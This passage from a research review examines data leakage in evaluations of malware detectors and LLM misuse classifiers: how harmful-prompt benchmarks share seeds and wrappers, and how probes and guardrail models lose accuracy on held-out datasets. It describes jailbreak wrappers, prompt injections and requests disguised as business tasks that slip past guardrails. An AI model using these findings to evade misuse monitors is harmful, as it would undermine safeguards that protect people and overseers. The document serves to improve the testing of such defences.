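No such method works well when one family is very large. Winwebsec makes up about 59 percent of Malicia (5,820 of 9,908 samples), so one of five folds must contain at least that share of the malware. When that fold is the test set, the classifier trains on less than half of the malware, and its recall mostly reflects a single family. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of Winwebsec and 70 percent of each of the other 52 families. Its recall would be 87 percent over all samples but 71 percent when averaged across families. Researchers can report both figures, or limit how many samples each family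 contributes, as Dambra and colleagues did.

Of MOTIF's 454 families, 131 have only one sample. A study of family classification has to leave these out, but a detection test can use them as valuable examples of new families. Even so, one sample is weak evidence of how well a detector handles its family.

Many apparent one-member families are files without a usable family name. In the five unlabelled collections that Sebastián and colleagues examined, AVClass found no name for 1.3 to 19.2 percent of the samples and put each of these in its own group. In the largest collection, these single-sample groups made up about 95 percent of all groups. Assigning them to folds at random could put many related samples in different folds.

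Discarding unnamed samples also biases the test, because antivirus products tend to agree on easy files. Joyce and colleagues give a similar warning about keeping only ClarAVy's most confident labels. It is also hard to tell automatically whether an unnamed file belongs to a new family. The MOTIF researchers tried three outlier-detection methods on 131 samples from new families and 297 from known ones. The method that found the most new-family samples caught 38 percent of them, but only 23 percent of the files it flagged were from new families, a lower share than random selection would give. A cautious approach is to link unnamed files to named ones where they are clearly similar, keep the rest out of training, and report recall on them separately.

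Removing near-duplicates before the split can also change which families are large. The Malimg family Obfuscator.AD has 142 images, all of them near-duplicates. Larson and Leach kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, which left this family and two others with no test images.

### Harmless files also have relatives

Versions of one harmless program can end up in both the training and test sets, and so can different products from one developer, which often share libraries and installers. Patel and colleagues split their malware by family but took the harmless files from the existing training and test sets of EMBER 2018, a public dataset, without grouping them.

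The usual sources of harmless files make grouping harder. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), which introduced the MalConv network, reports that researchers commonly take these files from a clean installation of Windows with a few popular applications. Most of the files come from Microsoft, so grouping by developer would put most of them in one group. The MalConv researchers instead trained on files from an antivirus company and used a Windows collection as a second test set. They considered this the stronger test because its files came from a different source than the training files.

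Download sites offer more variety, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) warns that many of their programs are packaged in installers such as Inno Setup. A classifier trained on these files may learn to recognise the installer. Since malware authors also use Inno Setup, grouping all files by similarity could also put harmless programs in the same groups as malware.

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, avoided such merging by grouping near-duplicates separately among harmless and malicious files. Using a fuzzy-hash threshold of 70, Choi sorted 1,195 Windows and Linux programs into 1,001 groups. Choi also calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, so that near-copies did not count as independent evidence. The groups averaged only 1.2 files each, so this method probably catches close copies but misses many files that are more distantly related.

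Grouping malware and harmless files separately also ignores related files with opposite labels. Some viruses attach themselves to a harmless program and keep a copy of it in the infected file. If the clean program is in the training data and the infected one is in the test set, the classifier has learned to treat much of the test file as harmless. This overlap can make the test harder instead of easier.

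### Which errors make a test too easy?

Splitting a family between the training and test sets causes family leakage, which usually makes a test on new families too easy. Assigning a sample to the wrong family has the same effect if its real relatives end up in the other set.

Merging unrelated families can make the test too hard, though it doesn't cause leakage. If 40 families use the same packer and a similarity method groups them together, holding out that group removes every malicious example of the packer from training. If some harmless training files use the packer, the classifier may even learn to treat it as a sign of harmless software. In practice, a new family would often use a packer that already appears in the malware training data, so the test would underestimate recall. Merging also leaves fewer independent groups, which makes the score less certain.

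When a claim is about new families, merging some groups unnecessarily is safer than leaving related samples in separate groups, because it is more likely to understate performance than to exaggerate it. But too much merging can make a balanced split impossible, since a chain of false links can join most of the dataset into one group.

Researchers seldom know the right threshold, so they should repeat the test at several and report the number of groups and the size of the largest group at each. Loosening the threshold puts more related files in the same group, and the score should fall as leakage declines. On the MaleVis benchmark, the drop in accuracy that Larson and Leach measured grew from 3.7 to 7.3 points as they loosened the threshold. If the score levels off over a range of thresholds, the choice within that range matters little. If it keeps falling while the largest group grows rapidly,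 false links may be removing useful training data, and researchers should check what the newly joined files have in common.

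## What is the equivalent of a family among misuse requests and malicious source code?

The closest equivalent of a malware family is a seed request (an original harmful request) together with all the versions rewritten from it. The match is imperfect. Members of a malware family share code, usually behave alike and often come from the same people, so one label covers several kinds of relationship. Requests can be related in one of these ways and not in others. Two requests may have the same aim but no wording in common, or share a long passage but have different aims. Researchers can therefore group requests in several ways.

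| Group | What its members have in common | Closest counterpart in malware |
|---|---|---|
| Seed request | One original request | Family |
| Wrapper | One framing or rewriting method | Packer or obfuscator |
| Source dataset | One team's collection method and labelling rules | Malware repository |
| Generating model | The typical phrasing of one language model | Compiler |
| Author or account | One person or organisation | Threat actor |
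| Attack technique sought | One kind of harm | Malware type |
| Date | The methods in circulation at the time | Date |

### Seed requests and wrappers

A wrapper is the framing or rewriting method applied to a seed request, such as presenting it as research or fiction. A wrapper designed to get a model to answer something it would otherwise refuse is often called a jailbreak. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, write a wrapped request as

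x = w(d(I))

where I is the intent, d(I) is the plain request and w is the wrapper. They call all the versions of one request an intent group. They applied seven kinds of wrapper to 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests and added two unwrapped versions of each harmful one, so 750 requests became 5,750 training examples. The harmless requests needed the same wrappers because a model trained only on wrapped harmful requests may learn to refuse anything in a wrapper. Packers and installers can mislead malware detectors in the same way.

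Every wrapped request belongs to two groups, its seed and its wrapper. A packed program likewise has a family and a packer, but malware researchers usually split by family and let the same packers appear in both the training and test sets. For requests, splitting by seed and splitting by wrapper both matter, because a user may put a new request in a well-known wrapper or an old request in a new one.

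Packing a program doesn't change its behaviour, but rewriting a request can change how a model responds to it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. In one of these, MalwareBench, models refused an average of 61 percent of the seed requests but 40 percent of the wrapped versions. Versions of one seed request can therefore differ much more to a language model than two images of the same program do to an image classifier.

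Requests can also be nearly identical without one being copied from the other. Malware analysts treat two independently written programs as separate families even if they do the same thing. Two people who separately ask for a program that records keystrokes may choose almost the same words, and a split based only on descent could put one request in the training set and the other in the test set.

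The seeds in a public dataset may be near-duplicates too. AdvBench is a widely reused set of 520 handwritten harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45 percent of them were nearly identical to another request in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school maths problems. Anyone splitting AdvBench by seed should first group these near-duplicates, and the groups will depend heavily on the threshold, as they do with fuzzy hashes of malware.

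Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a guardrail model for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. One of their test sets contains 6,355 requests made by altering 795 originals in eight ways, such as transliteration and random capitals. Where possible, they also paired each harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, such as fascism and the history of fascism. If a harmless request is in the training data and its harmful counterpart is in the test set, the shared vocabulary may make the harmful one harder to catch. It therefore seems sensible to keep such pairs on the same side of the split, as with infected programs and their clean originals.

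### When does a wrapper count as new?

Researchers who study jailbreaks often use "family" to mean a wrapper or attack method. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on twelve jailbreak families in this sense. In the published data for one family, the prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A detector could score well on that set by recognising the request alone, so *Beyond AUROC* combines the method with 850 different requests and also tests those requests without the added string. Three of the other families use the same paraphrasing method with different language models, so a detector tested on one of them may have trained on similar prompts from the other two.

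*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test that holds out one type of jailbreak at a time and trains on the rest. Three of the types belong to a broader category, privilege escalation. When one of these is held out, the other two stay in training, so the jailbreak wrapper is of a new type but a familiar category. Holding out the whole category would be a stricter test, but would leave less training data. Among the tests that held out a single type, the one for character role-play, the most common type, had the smallest training set.

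### Source datasets

The source dataset is usually the easiest group to use because its name comes with the data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) splits nine datasets in two ways. The first split shuffles all the prompts and uses hashes to check that no text is in both the training and test data. This check misses rewritten versions of the same seed prompt, so they can still end up in both. The second split uses four datasets for training and the remaining five for testing.

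Splitting by dataset keeps seeds apart only if no dataset on one side contains requests taken from a dataset on the other. The five test datasets include AdvBench, HarmBench (another collection of harmful requests) and JailbreakBench, which includes some requests from the other two. Because all three are test datasets, this overlap doesn't put the same request in both training and test data. Training on AdvBench and testing on JailbreakBench would hold out a dataset but could still test the classifier on requests from its training data.

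Sometimes one dataset contains all of another. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, reports that the classifier's training data included the test sets of PL-Guard, a benchmark that might otherwise have been used to evaluate it. Another benchmark had 149 of its 1,000 test rows in the training data. These were removed, but the search covered only exact text matches (ignoring capitals and spacing), and the paper acknowledges that near-duplicates would pass.

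Oblakov and colleagues found that their training data overlapped with at least 27.1 percent of a Russian test set of prompt injections (instructions meant to override a system's own). For three public test sets, the overlap was at least 21.3 percent for the prompts in Aegis-2.0, 10.0 percent for the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2 percent for ToxicChat. The search did not match texts across languages, and it found little overlap for the English prompt injections, although these and the Russian ones are translations of the same 4,417 items. If translations count as variants of a seed, the English test set is probably no more independent of the training data than the Russian one.

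Even a dataset with a column for the source may not support a clean split. *SoK* (2025) introduces JailbreakDB, which merges prompts from many earlier studies. Its source label can refer to a dataset, a larger collection or an attack method, so splitting by it would mix different kinds of group. Another column records whether a prompt has a wrapper, but not which one, and no column identifies the seed.

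Examples from the same source also share collection methods and labelling rules, so a classifier can use signs of the source as a shortcut to the label. File size was such a shortcut for Android apps from VirusShare. Length or tone could be one for prompts if the harmful ones come from a research collection and the harmless ones from ordinary chats.

### Generating models and accounts

Many collections now contain prompts written by language models. CySecBench, with 12,662 prompts about cyberattacks, is one of the largest. According to Young and Moody's review, one model produced 657 malicious terms, a second wrote prompts based on those terms, and two more filtered and rephrased the results. CySecBench therefore has about 19 prompts per term on average.

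A model that generates prompts can leave similar traces in unrelated prompts, much as a compiler does in unrelated programs. Grouping CySecBench by generating model would put every prompt in one group and make a split impossible. Grouping by the term each prompt was based on would be more practical and closer to a family, though prompts based on related terms could still be near-duplicates. The generating model matters most when it wrote only the harmful examples, because a classifier can then rely on the model's phrasing instead of learning to recognize harm.

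An account is the counterpart of a patient in medical data. A user whose request is refused may reword it many times, and these versions all come from the same original request even if nobody labelled them as related. Keeping all of a user's requests on one side of the split would prevent these versions from appearing in both the training and test data. But a user, like a threat actor, can have many unrelated aims, and can also open several accounts. Public collections of malicious-code prompts consist mainly of requests that researchers wrote or generated, so only companies with real usage records can readily split by account.

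### Attack techniques and dates

The attack technique corresponds to a malware type, because it describes what the requester wants, not where the text came from. CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, began with 100 prompts for each of ten categories drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, such as privilege escalation and data theft. Two requests in the same category may be unrelated. Holding out a whole category is a harder test than holding out seeds, because the classifier has no labelled examples of that kind of attack.

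It is also hard to apply across collections, because their categories don't match. CySecBench has 10, MOCHA 13 and ASTRA 41, and Young and Moody needed 22 to cover all thirteen collections. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used clustering by meaning to compare five broader safety benchmarks. They found six main categories of harm, which the benchmarks covered to different degrees. This clustering can reveal shared topics, but not whether one benchmark contains requests copied from another.

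Splitting jailbreaks by date works much as it does for malware. A popular jailbreak template can stay in use for months, so it may appear on both sides of the split. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) shows one way to trace such reuse. It compared the first 150 characters of each jailbreak in one collection with 76 known templates from another, and removed 18 jailbreaks whose dates conflicted with those of the matching template. This method would miss a template if a user put a new sentence in front of it.

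### How do malicious-code prompt collections descend from one another?

Young and Moody's review makes it possible to trace the origin of many prompts. The table shows eight of the collections, or parts of them.

| Collection | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Written by hand; 129 ask for working code |
| RMCBench | 473 | Handwritten requests combined with templates |
| MCGTest | 406 | Based on malicious code from GitHub and examples written by language models |
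| JailbreakBench | 100 | New requests, plus some from AdvBench and HarmBench |
| CySecBench | 12,662 | Generated by language models from 657 terms |
| MalwareBench | 3,520 | 320 handwritten requests, each with 11 wrappers |
| MOCHA | over 10,000 | Generated by language models from 387 seeds |
| JAWS-0 | 182 | Reused from RMCBench |

The number of prompts in a benchmark doesn't reliably indicate how many independent requests it contains. MalwareBench is more than seven times as large as RMCBench, but has only 320 seeds. Each of its prompts has ten relatives, so under a random 80/20 split, the chance that a test prompt has at least one relative in the training data is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or more than 99.9999 percent. Almost every prompt in the test set is therefore a variant of a request in the training data.

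Collections with different names can also share prompts. The prompts in JAWS-0, part of the JAWS-Bench test of AI coding agents, come from RMCBench. A classifier trained on RMCBench and tested on JAWS-0 would have every test request in its training data. Prompts in MCGTest can be related in another way. Many are based on existing malicious programs, so two prompts with little wording in common could still be based on programs from the same malware family.

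### Do the prompt banks measure overlap between collections?

Young and Moody also combined several collections into two larger prompt banks, mainly to separate requests for working code from requests for information. For the first, described in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), they started with 17,175 prompts from AdvBench, RMCBench, MalwareBench and CySecBench. They reduced these to 3,133 candidates, had five language models classify them, and released 1,942.

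Much of the reduction came from keeping only MalwareBench's 320 seeds. The paper gives two different explanations for cutting CySecBench from 12,662 prompts to 1,820. The methods section describes a filter that keeps prompts phrased as instructions to write code, while the results section refers to merging groups of paraphrases. The filter would keep two paraphrases if both asked for code, so it is unclear how many distinct requests the 1,820 prompts represent.

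*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes the second bank, which has 6,675 prompts from eight collections. It includes all 3,133 candidates from the first bank. If a developer trained a classifier on the 1,942 prompts in the first release and tested it on the whole second bank, 29 percent of the test prompts would be exact copies of training prompts.

For both banks, Young and Moody describe removing duplicates within each collection but don't mention searching for near-duplicates between collections. The first bank's 1,554 requests for code include 1,551 distinct texts, and all three repeats are from RMCBench. This suggests that none of these requests appears word for word in more than one of the four collections, but it doesn't rule out paraphrases. The review makes no new measurements, so it can trace only the reuse that the collections' creators reported.

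Wu and colleagues compared 250 AdvBench requests with those in HarmBench and found no matches, even after ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. When they compared the requests by meaning, they found related aims but no duplicated prompts. They don't claim that the two sets are fully independent, and they give no similarity score to show how close the related requests are.

Young and Moody recommend that future collections state how many prompts are seeds and how many are paraphrases. Giving every prompt one identifier for its seed and another for its wrapper would be more useful for splitting. This information must have been available when MalwareBench's prompts were generated, whereas malware researchers usually have to infer families from the finished files.

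### Cloned packages and campaigns in npm and PyPI

Malicious source code is closer to ordinary malware, because related samples often contain copied code. Much of the research on it concerns npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. Attackers upload packages that steal data or install other malware, and may publish similar code under many names. Researchers call the packages from one operation a campaign. Packages in a campaign share code, as members of a malware family do, and they also share a publisher, like malware grouped by threat actor.

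Campaigns can make up a large part of a small dataset. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) reports 58 previously unknown malicious packages, 38 in npm and 20 in PyPI. The researchers identified seven campaigns in npm, the largest with 12 packages, nearly a third of the npm total. PyPI had five, the largest with four packages, and one campaign spanned both registries. Only four of the 58 packages contained obfuscated code, so comparing source text should reveal most close copies.

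*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports 22 campaigns among 92 malicious PyPI packages that a detector caught in newly published data. Those 92 packages were 43 percent of the malicious packages in that data. A detector that recognises one package in a campaign will probably catch the others too, so the caught packages may be more clustered than the missed ones. Neither study gives a duplication rate for the large datasets used for training.

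Combining public datasets could add more duplicates. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) draws on five academic collections of malicious npm packages, with 2,113, 1,159, 935, 567 and 230 entries. The collections may overlap, so the total of 5,004 is an upper limit on the number of distinct samples. Each entry is a package version, so several releases of one malicious package can count separately. The harmless set includes only the latest version of each of 7,288 packages. A random split could therefore put versions of the same malicious package in both the training and test sets, while each harmless package would appear in only one.

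*Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes Amalfi, a system that combines trained classifiers with a separate clone detector, which looks for copies of known malicious packages. In one week Amalfi found 95 new malicious packages, compared with 643 known before. On one day, a classifier found 16 malicious packages and the clone detector added two copies. As with Liu and colleagues' lookup for Android malware, a system that can already match copies needs its classifier mainly for the first package of a campaign.

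Some other detectors have been tested on data that wasn't split by campaign. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tests a PyPI detector on a held-out 20 percent of its data, newer packages, obfuscated versions of test packages, and npm packages. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) describes running a detector on newly published packages until the end of October 2023, covering 599,493 PyPI versions and 324,145 npm versions. Held-out data can contain copies of training packages, and a campaign can continue past a cutoff date. Switching from PyPI to npm doesn't guarantee a new campaign either, since at least one campaign has appeared in both.

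To test a detector on new campaigns, researchers would have to identify the campaigns before splitting the data. *One Detector Fits All* identified campaigns only among packages that its detector had already caught. Copied code would be a good starting point, but it might not work for packages written with AI. If an attacker asks a language model for a fresh version each time, the packages could have the same purpose and publisher but very little code in common. Researchers would then need other evidence of a shared origin, such as the publishing account or the server that receives the stolen data.

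## How do misuse classifiers score on sources and attack types they were not trained on?

Scores usually fall, sometimes almost to zero, but the size of the drop depends on what else changes with the source. Few public datasets record the seed or author of each request, so researchers mostly hold out whole datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all but one dataset, test on that one, and repeat for each. The held-out dataset may differ from the others in its seeds, formatting and labelling rules, and may contain a kind of attack that the training data lacks.

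Most of these tests cover attacks on chatbots and AI agents in general, with only a small part devoted to requests for cyberattack help. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and extraction attacks, which try to make a model reveal hidden information such as a password. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email or other document that the model will read.

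### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47 percent of them malicious. Two of the datasets contained attempts to extract the same password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out one at a time. The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message.

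| Monitored model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on held-out datasets than in cross-validation (a point is 0.01 of AUC). The rounded figures for the smallest model give a gap of 16.9. The Llama probe ranked a harmless sample above a harmful one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, and in 88 of every 1,000 when each dataset was held out. The official test splits that six of the datasets provide did not show this drop. The probe's AUC on them was 0.997, because it had trained on other samples from the same datasets.

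| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, so the gaps are approximate. Mosscap's official split has 27,728 samples and its held-out test has 10,114. The deepset split has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap is about three prompts.

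An average over datasets poorly predicts how a probe will score on any particular new source. When each dataset was held out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9 percent of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in software tools' output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

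### Do the probes recognise the dataset?

A probe could do well in cross-validation by learning source shortcuts, for example that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. The activations contain enough information for this. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset each sample came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time using raw activations and 96.6 percent using features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a long list of mostly zero values, each intended to represent one concept. Guessing would be right 5.6 percent of the time.

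This doesn't show that the misuse probe uses the same information. To investigate that, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset:

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Here w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if r_j was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28 percent) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44 percent) were shortcuts on Gemma. The Llama share rises from 14 to 56 percent as the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

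A feature can also have a low r_j without being a shortcut. For example, a feature that responds to password-extraction attempts would lose weight when Mosscap was removed from the training data, because nearly all such attempts come from Mosscap. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap. Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

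Another experiment suggests why information that identifies a dataset is hard to separate from information that helps to detect attacks. Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, and accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy should have risen if the removed directions had held only shortcuts, so some of what identifies a dataset evidently also helps to detect attacks, as one would expect when datasets specialise in different attacks. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

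### One-class datasets and pooled scores

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of them also identifies the label. This can't explain the whole gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both classes. That check is imperfect because one of the five, WildJailbreak, is 91 percent malicious, and the probes apparently still trained on the one-class datasets.

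Adding the sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, raises that gap to 41.1 points. BIPIA is 95 percent malicious and was built by inserting attack instructions into emails, code and tables, so many of its 15,000 samples are probably variants of the same instructions. That would cause ordinary family leakage in cross-validation. Inconsistent labels could also lower the scores on mixed datasets. If two teams disagree about whether role-play counts as an attack, a probe that learned one team's rule will make mistakes on the other's data even if it uses no shortcut.

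Fomin's AUC calculation may exaggerate the gap. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a separate probe for each held-out dataset, and the calculation pools the probes' scores before ranking them. Suppose one probe gives the harmless samples in its test set 0.1 and the harmful ones 0.3, while another gives 0.5 and 0.8. Each probe separates its own samples perfectly, but in the pooled ranking the first probe's harmful samples fall below the second's harmless ones. If all four groups are the same size, AUC drops from 1 to 0.75. Cross-validation also pools scores, but its five probes train on nearly the same mixture of data, so their scales should differ less.

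The probes' scales differed, with the best threshold ranging from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. AUC within a single dataset avoids the pooling problem because one probe scores all the samples. On the mixed datasets, this AUC ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard, so at least some of the failure is not caused by pooling. It is unknown how much of the 8.4-point gap on Llama comes from pooling.

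Two other factors make the gap look smaller. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of samples had an exact duplicate in another dataset, and all of these samples were harmless. When one dataset was held out, the copies in other datasets stayed in training, so leave-one-dataset-out testing did not remove all leakage. Some harmless datasets were also easy under either test, which brings the average gap closer to zero. For example, the Llama probe classified 99.6 percent of Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, as harmless even when it was held out.

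### Holding out a whole category of attack

Holding out one dataset usually leaves others of the same type in the training data, so Fomin repeated the test on Llama with whole categories held out.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
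| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Both datasets of harmful requests contain only malicious samples, so accuracy in the first row equals recall. The next two rows also include some harmless samples. The drop for harmful requests is probably large because AdvBench and HarmBench, the only two datasets in that category, are similar. Their activations had an average similarity of 0.625 with each other, compared with 0.550 with other datasets. Recall on HarmBench was already low when AdvBench was in the training data, so most of the additional loss was presumably on AdvBench.

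AdvBench and HarmBench are similar in subject and phrasing, but that doesn't make them a family in the malware sense. Fomin found no malicious duplicates between datasets, and Wu and colleagues found none when they compared part of AdvBench with HarmBench. Removing both datasets from training also removes the only two collections devoted to plain harmful requests. The probe is then trained on jailbreaks and injections, so the drop from 71.1 to 44.6 percent partly reflects a change of task.

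For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on another dataset of the same category hardly helped. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were removed from training. Datasets in the same category may therefore have little in common that a classifier can use.

The type of attack also affects how well finished guardrail models perform. Fomin ran Meta's LlamaGuard 3 on the same data, and it caught 97.4 percent of the harmful requests but only 28.9 percent of the jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 3.0 percent. At the same false positive rate, the Llama probe, tested with each dataset held out, caught 63.9 percent of the harmful requests and 55.6 percent of the jailbreaks. This comparison may favour LlamaGuard, because nothing was held out of its training data.

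### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven remedies, six of them on Llama. The changes below are in accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the probe to hide which dataset a sample came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
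| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless samples | −0.1 to 0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these methods closed a gap of 8 points or more. The first was also unstable, adding 13 points on BIPIA but subtracting 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) had more success by changing what the monitored model reads. They appended a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers. They tested this on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious samples, again holding out one at a time. The averages below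 are calculated from their results for those nine.

| Monitored model | AUC without the instruction | AUC with it | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |

AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. For example, AUC for Llama on HarmBench rose from 0.809 to 0.911. David and Fomin rank every dataset's malicious samples against the same harmless ones, but the scores still come from separately trained probes. They therefore advise giving more weight to the differences than to the absolute values. Recall at a 1 percent false positive rate is also noisy, because it depends on a few high-scoring harmless samples.

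The researchers also tried the meaningless class names "A" and "B". On Llama, AUC rose by nearly as much as with the real names, which suggests that asking for any classification makes harmful inputs easier to separate from harmless ones. But recall at 1 percent false positives fell by 8 points with the meaningless names, while it rose by 20 with the real ones. AUC can therefore rise even when recall falls at the low false positive rates where a deployed classifier would operate.

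On Llama, probes also did better when they combined information from all of a prompt's tokens. Without any added instruction, their AUC was 0.920 to 0.934, compared with 0.897 for the probe that read one token. Google's cyber-misuse probes combine information from many tokens too. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between scores on familiar and held-out datasets, and they didn't run the ordinary cross-validation needed to measure how much of it remains. Even with the instruction, the Llama probe missed about half of the attacks from held-out datasets at a 1 percent false positive rate.

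### Probes that learned from two datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop with far less varied training data. Each probe was trained only on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Probes on seven language models were more than 98 percent accurate on unused prompts from the same two datasets. But they caught only 0 to 30.5 percent of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 percent of those in AdvBench, although they correctly passed 79 to 95 percent of Dolly's harmless prompts.

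In this design, all the benign examples come from one dataset and all the malicious ones from another, so a probe can score high by learning any difference between the two. Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. A probe that learned to treat questions as malicious would do very well on these two datasets but miss AdvBench, which phrases its requests as instructions. Fomin's Llama probe caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench after training on the 16 other datasets. The probes differed in other ways, but more varied training data probably explains much of the difference in results. Dambra and colleagues likewise found that malware detectors did better on unseen families when trained on more families.

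To find out what patterns the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained probes on AdvBench and three other malicious datasets, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in those datasets with harmless ones. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The phrasing of a request therefore strongly affected the score, even when the request was harmless.

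However, the cleaned prompts were an unusually hard test, because many were probably near-copies of malicious training prompts with the opposite label, like a clean program whose infected copy is in the training data. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. This is better evidence that probes react to individual words.

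A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually more than 95 percent accurate on prompts held out from its training datasets. Vocabulary is therefore usually enough to tell these datasets apart, though the probes may not have relied on it. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models may have seen these public datasets in pretraining, so this result doesn't show how well they would judge new requests.

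### Ten guardrail models and a 57-point drop

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. That is only one model's result, and Young reports the same comparison for nine of the ten, including the four below.

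| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

The different proportions of harmless prompts in the two sets explain most of LlamaGuard's drop in accuracy. About 38 percent of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7 percent of the new ones. On the two sets combined, LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3 percent of the harmless prompts and caught 21.8 percent of the harmful ones. If those rates had been the same on each set, its accuracy would still have fallen 24 points, from about 51 percent on the public prompts to 27 percent on the new ones.

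Qwen3Guard's drop, by contrast, is a real loss of recall. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36 percent of the harmful new ones. The loss has several possible causes. Young wrote the new prompts to be subtle, presenting harmful aims as business or research tasks. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to a vendor database. A guardrail might pass this request because its developers set a different standard for harm, or because it hasn't learned to recognise that kind of deception.

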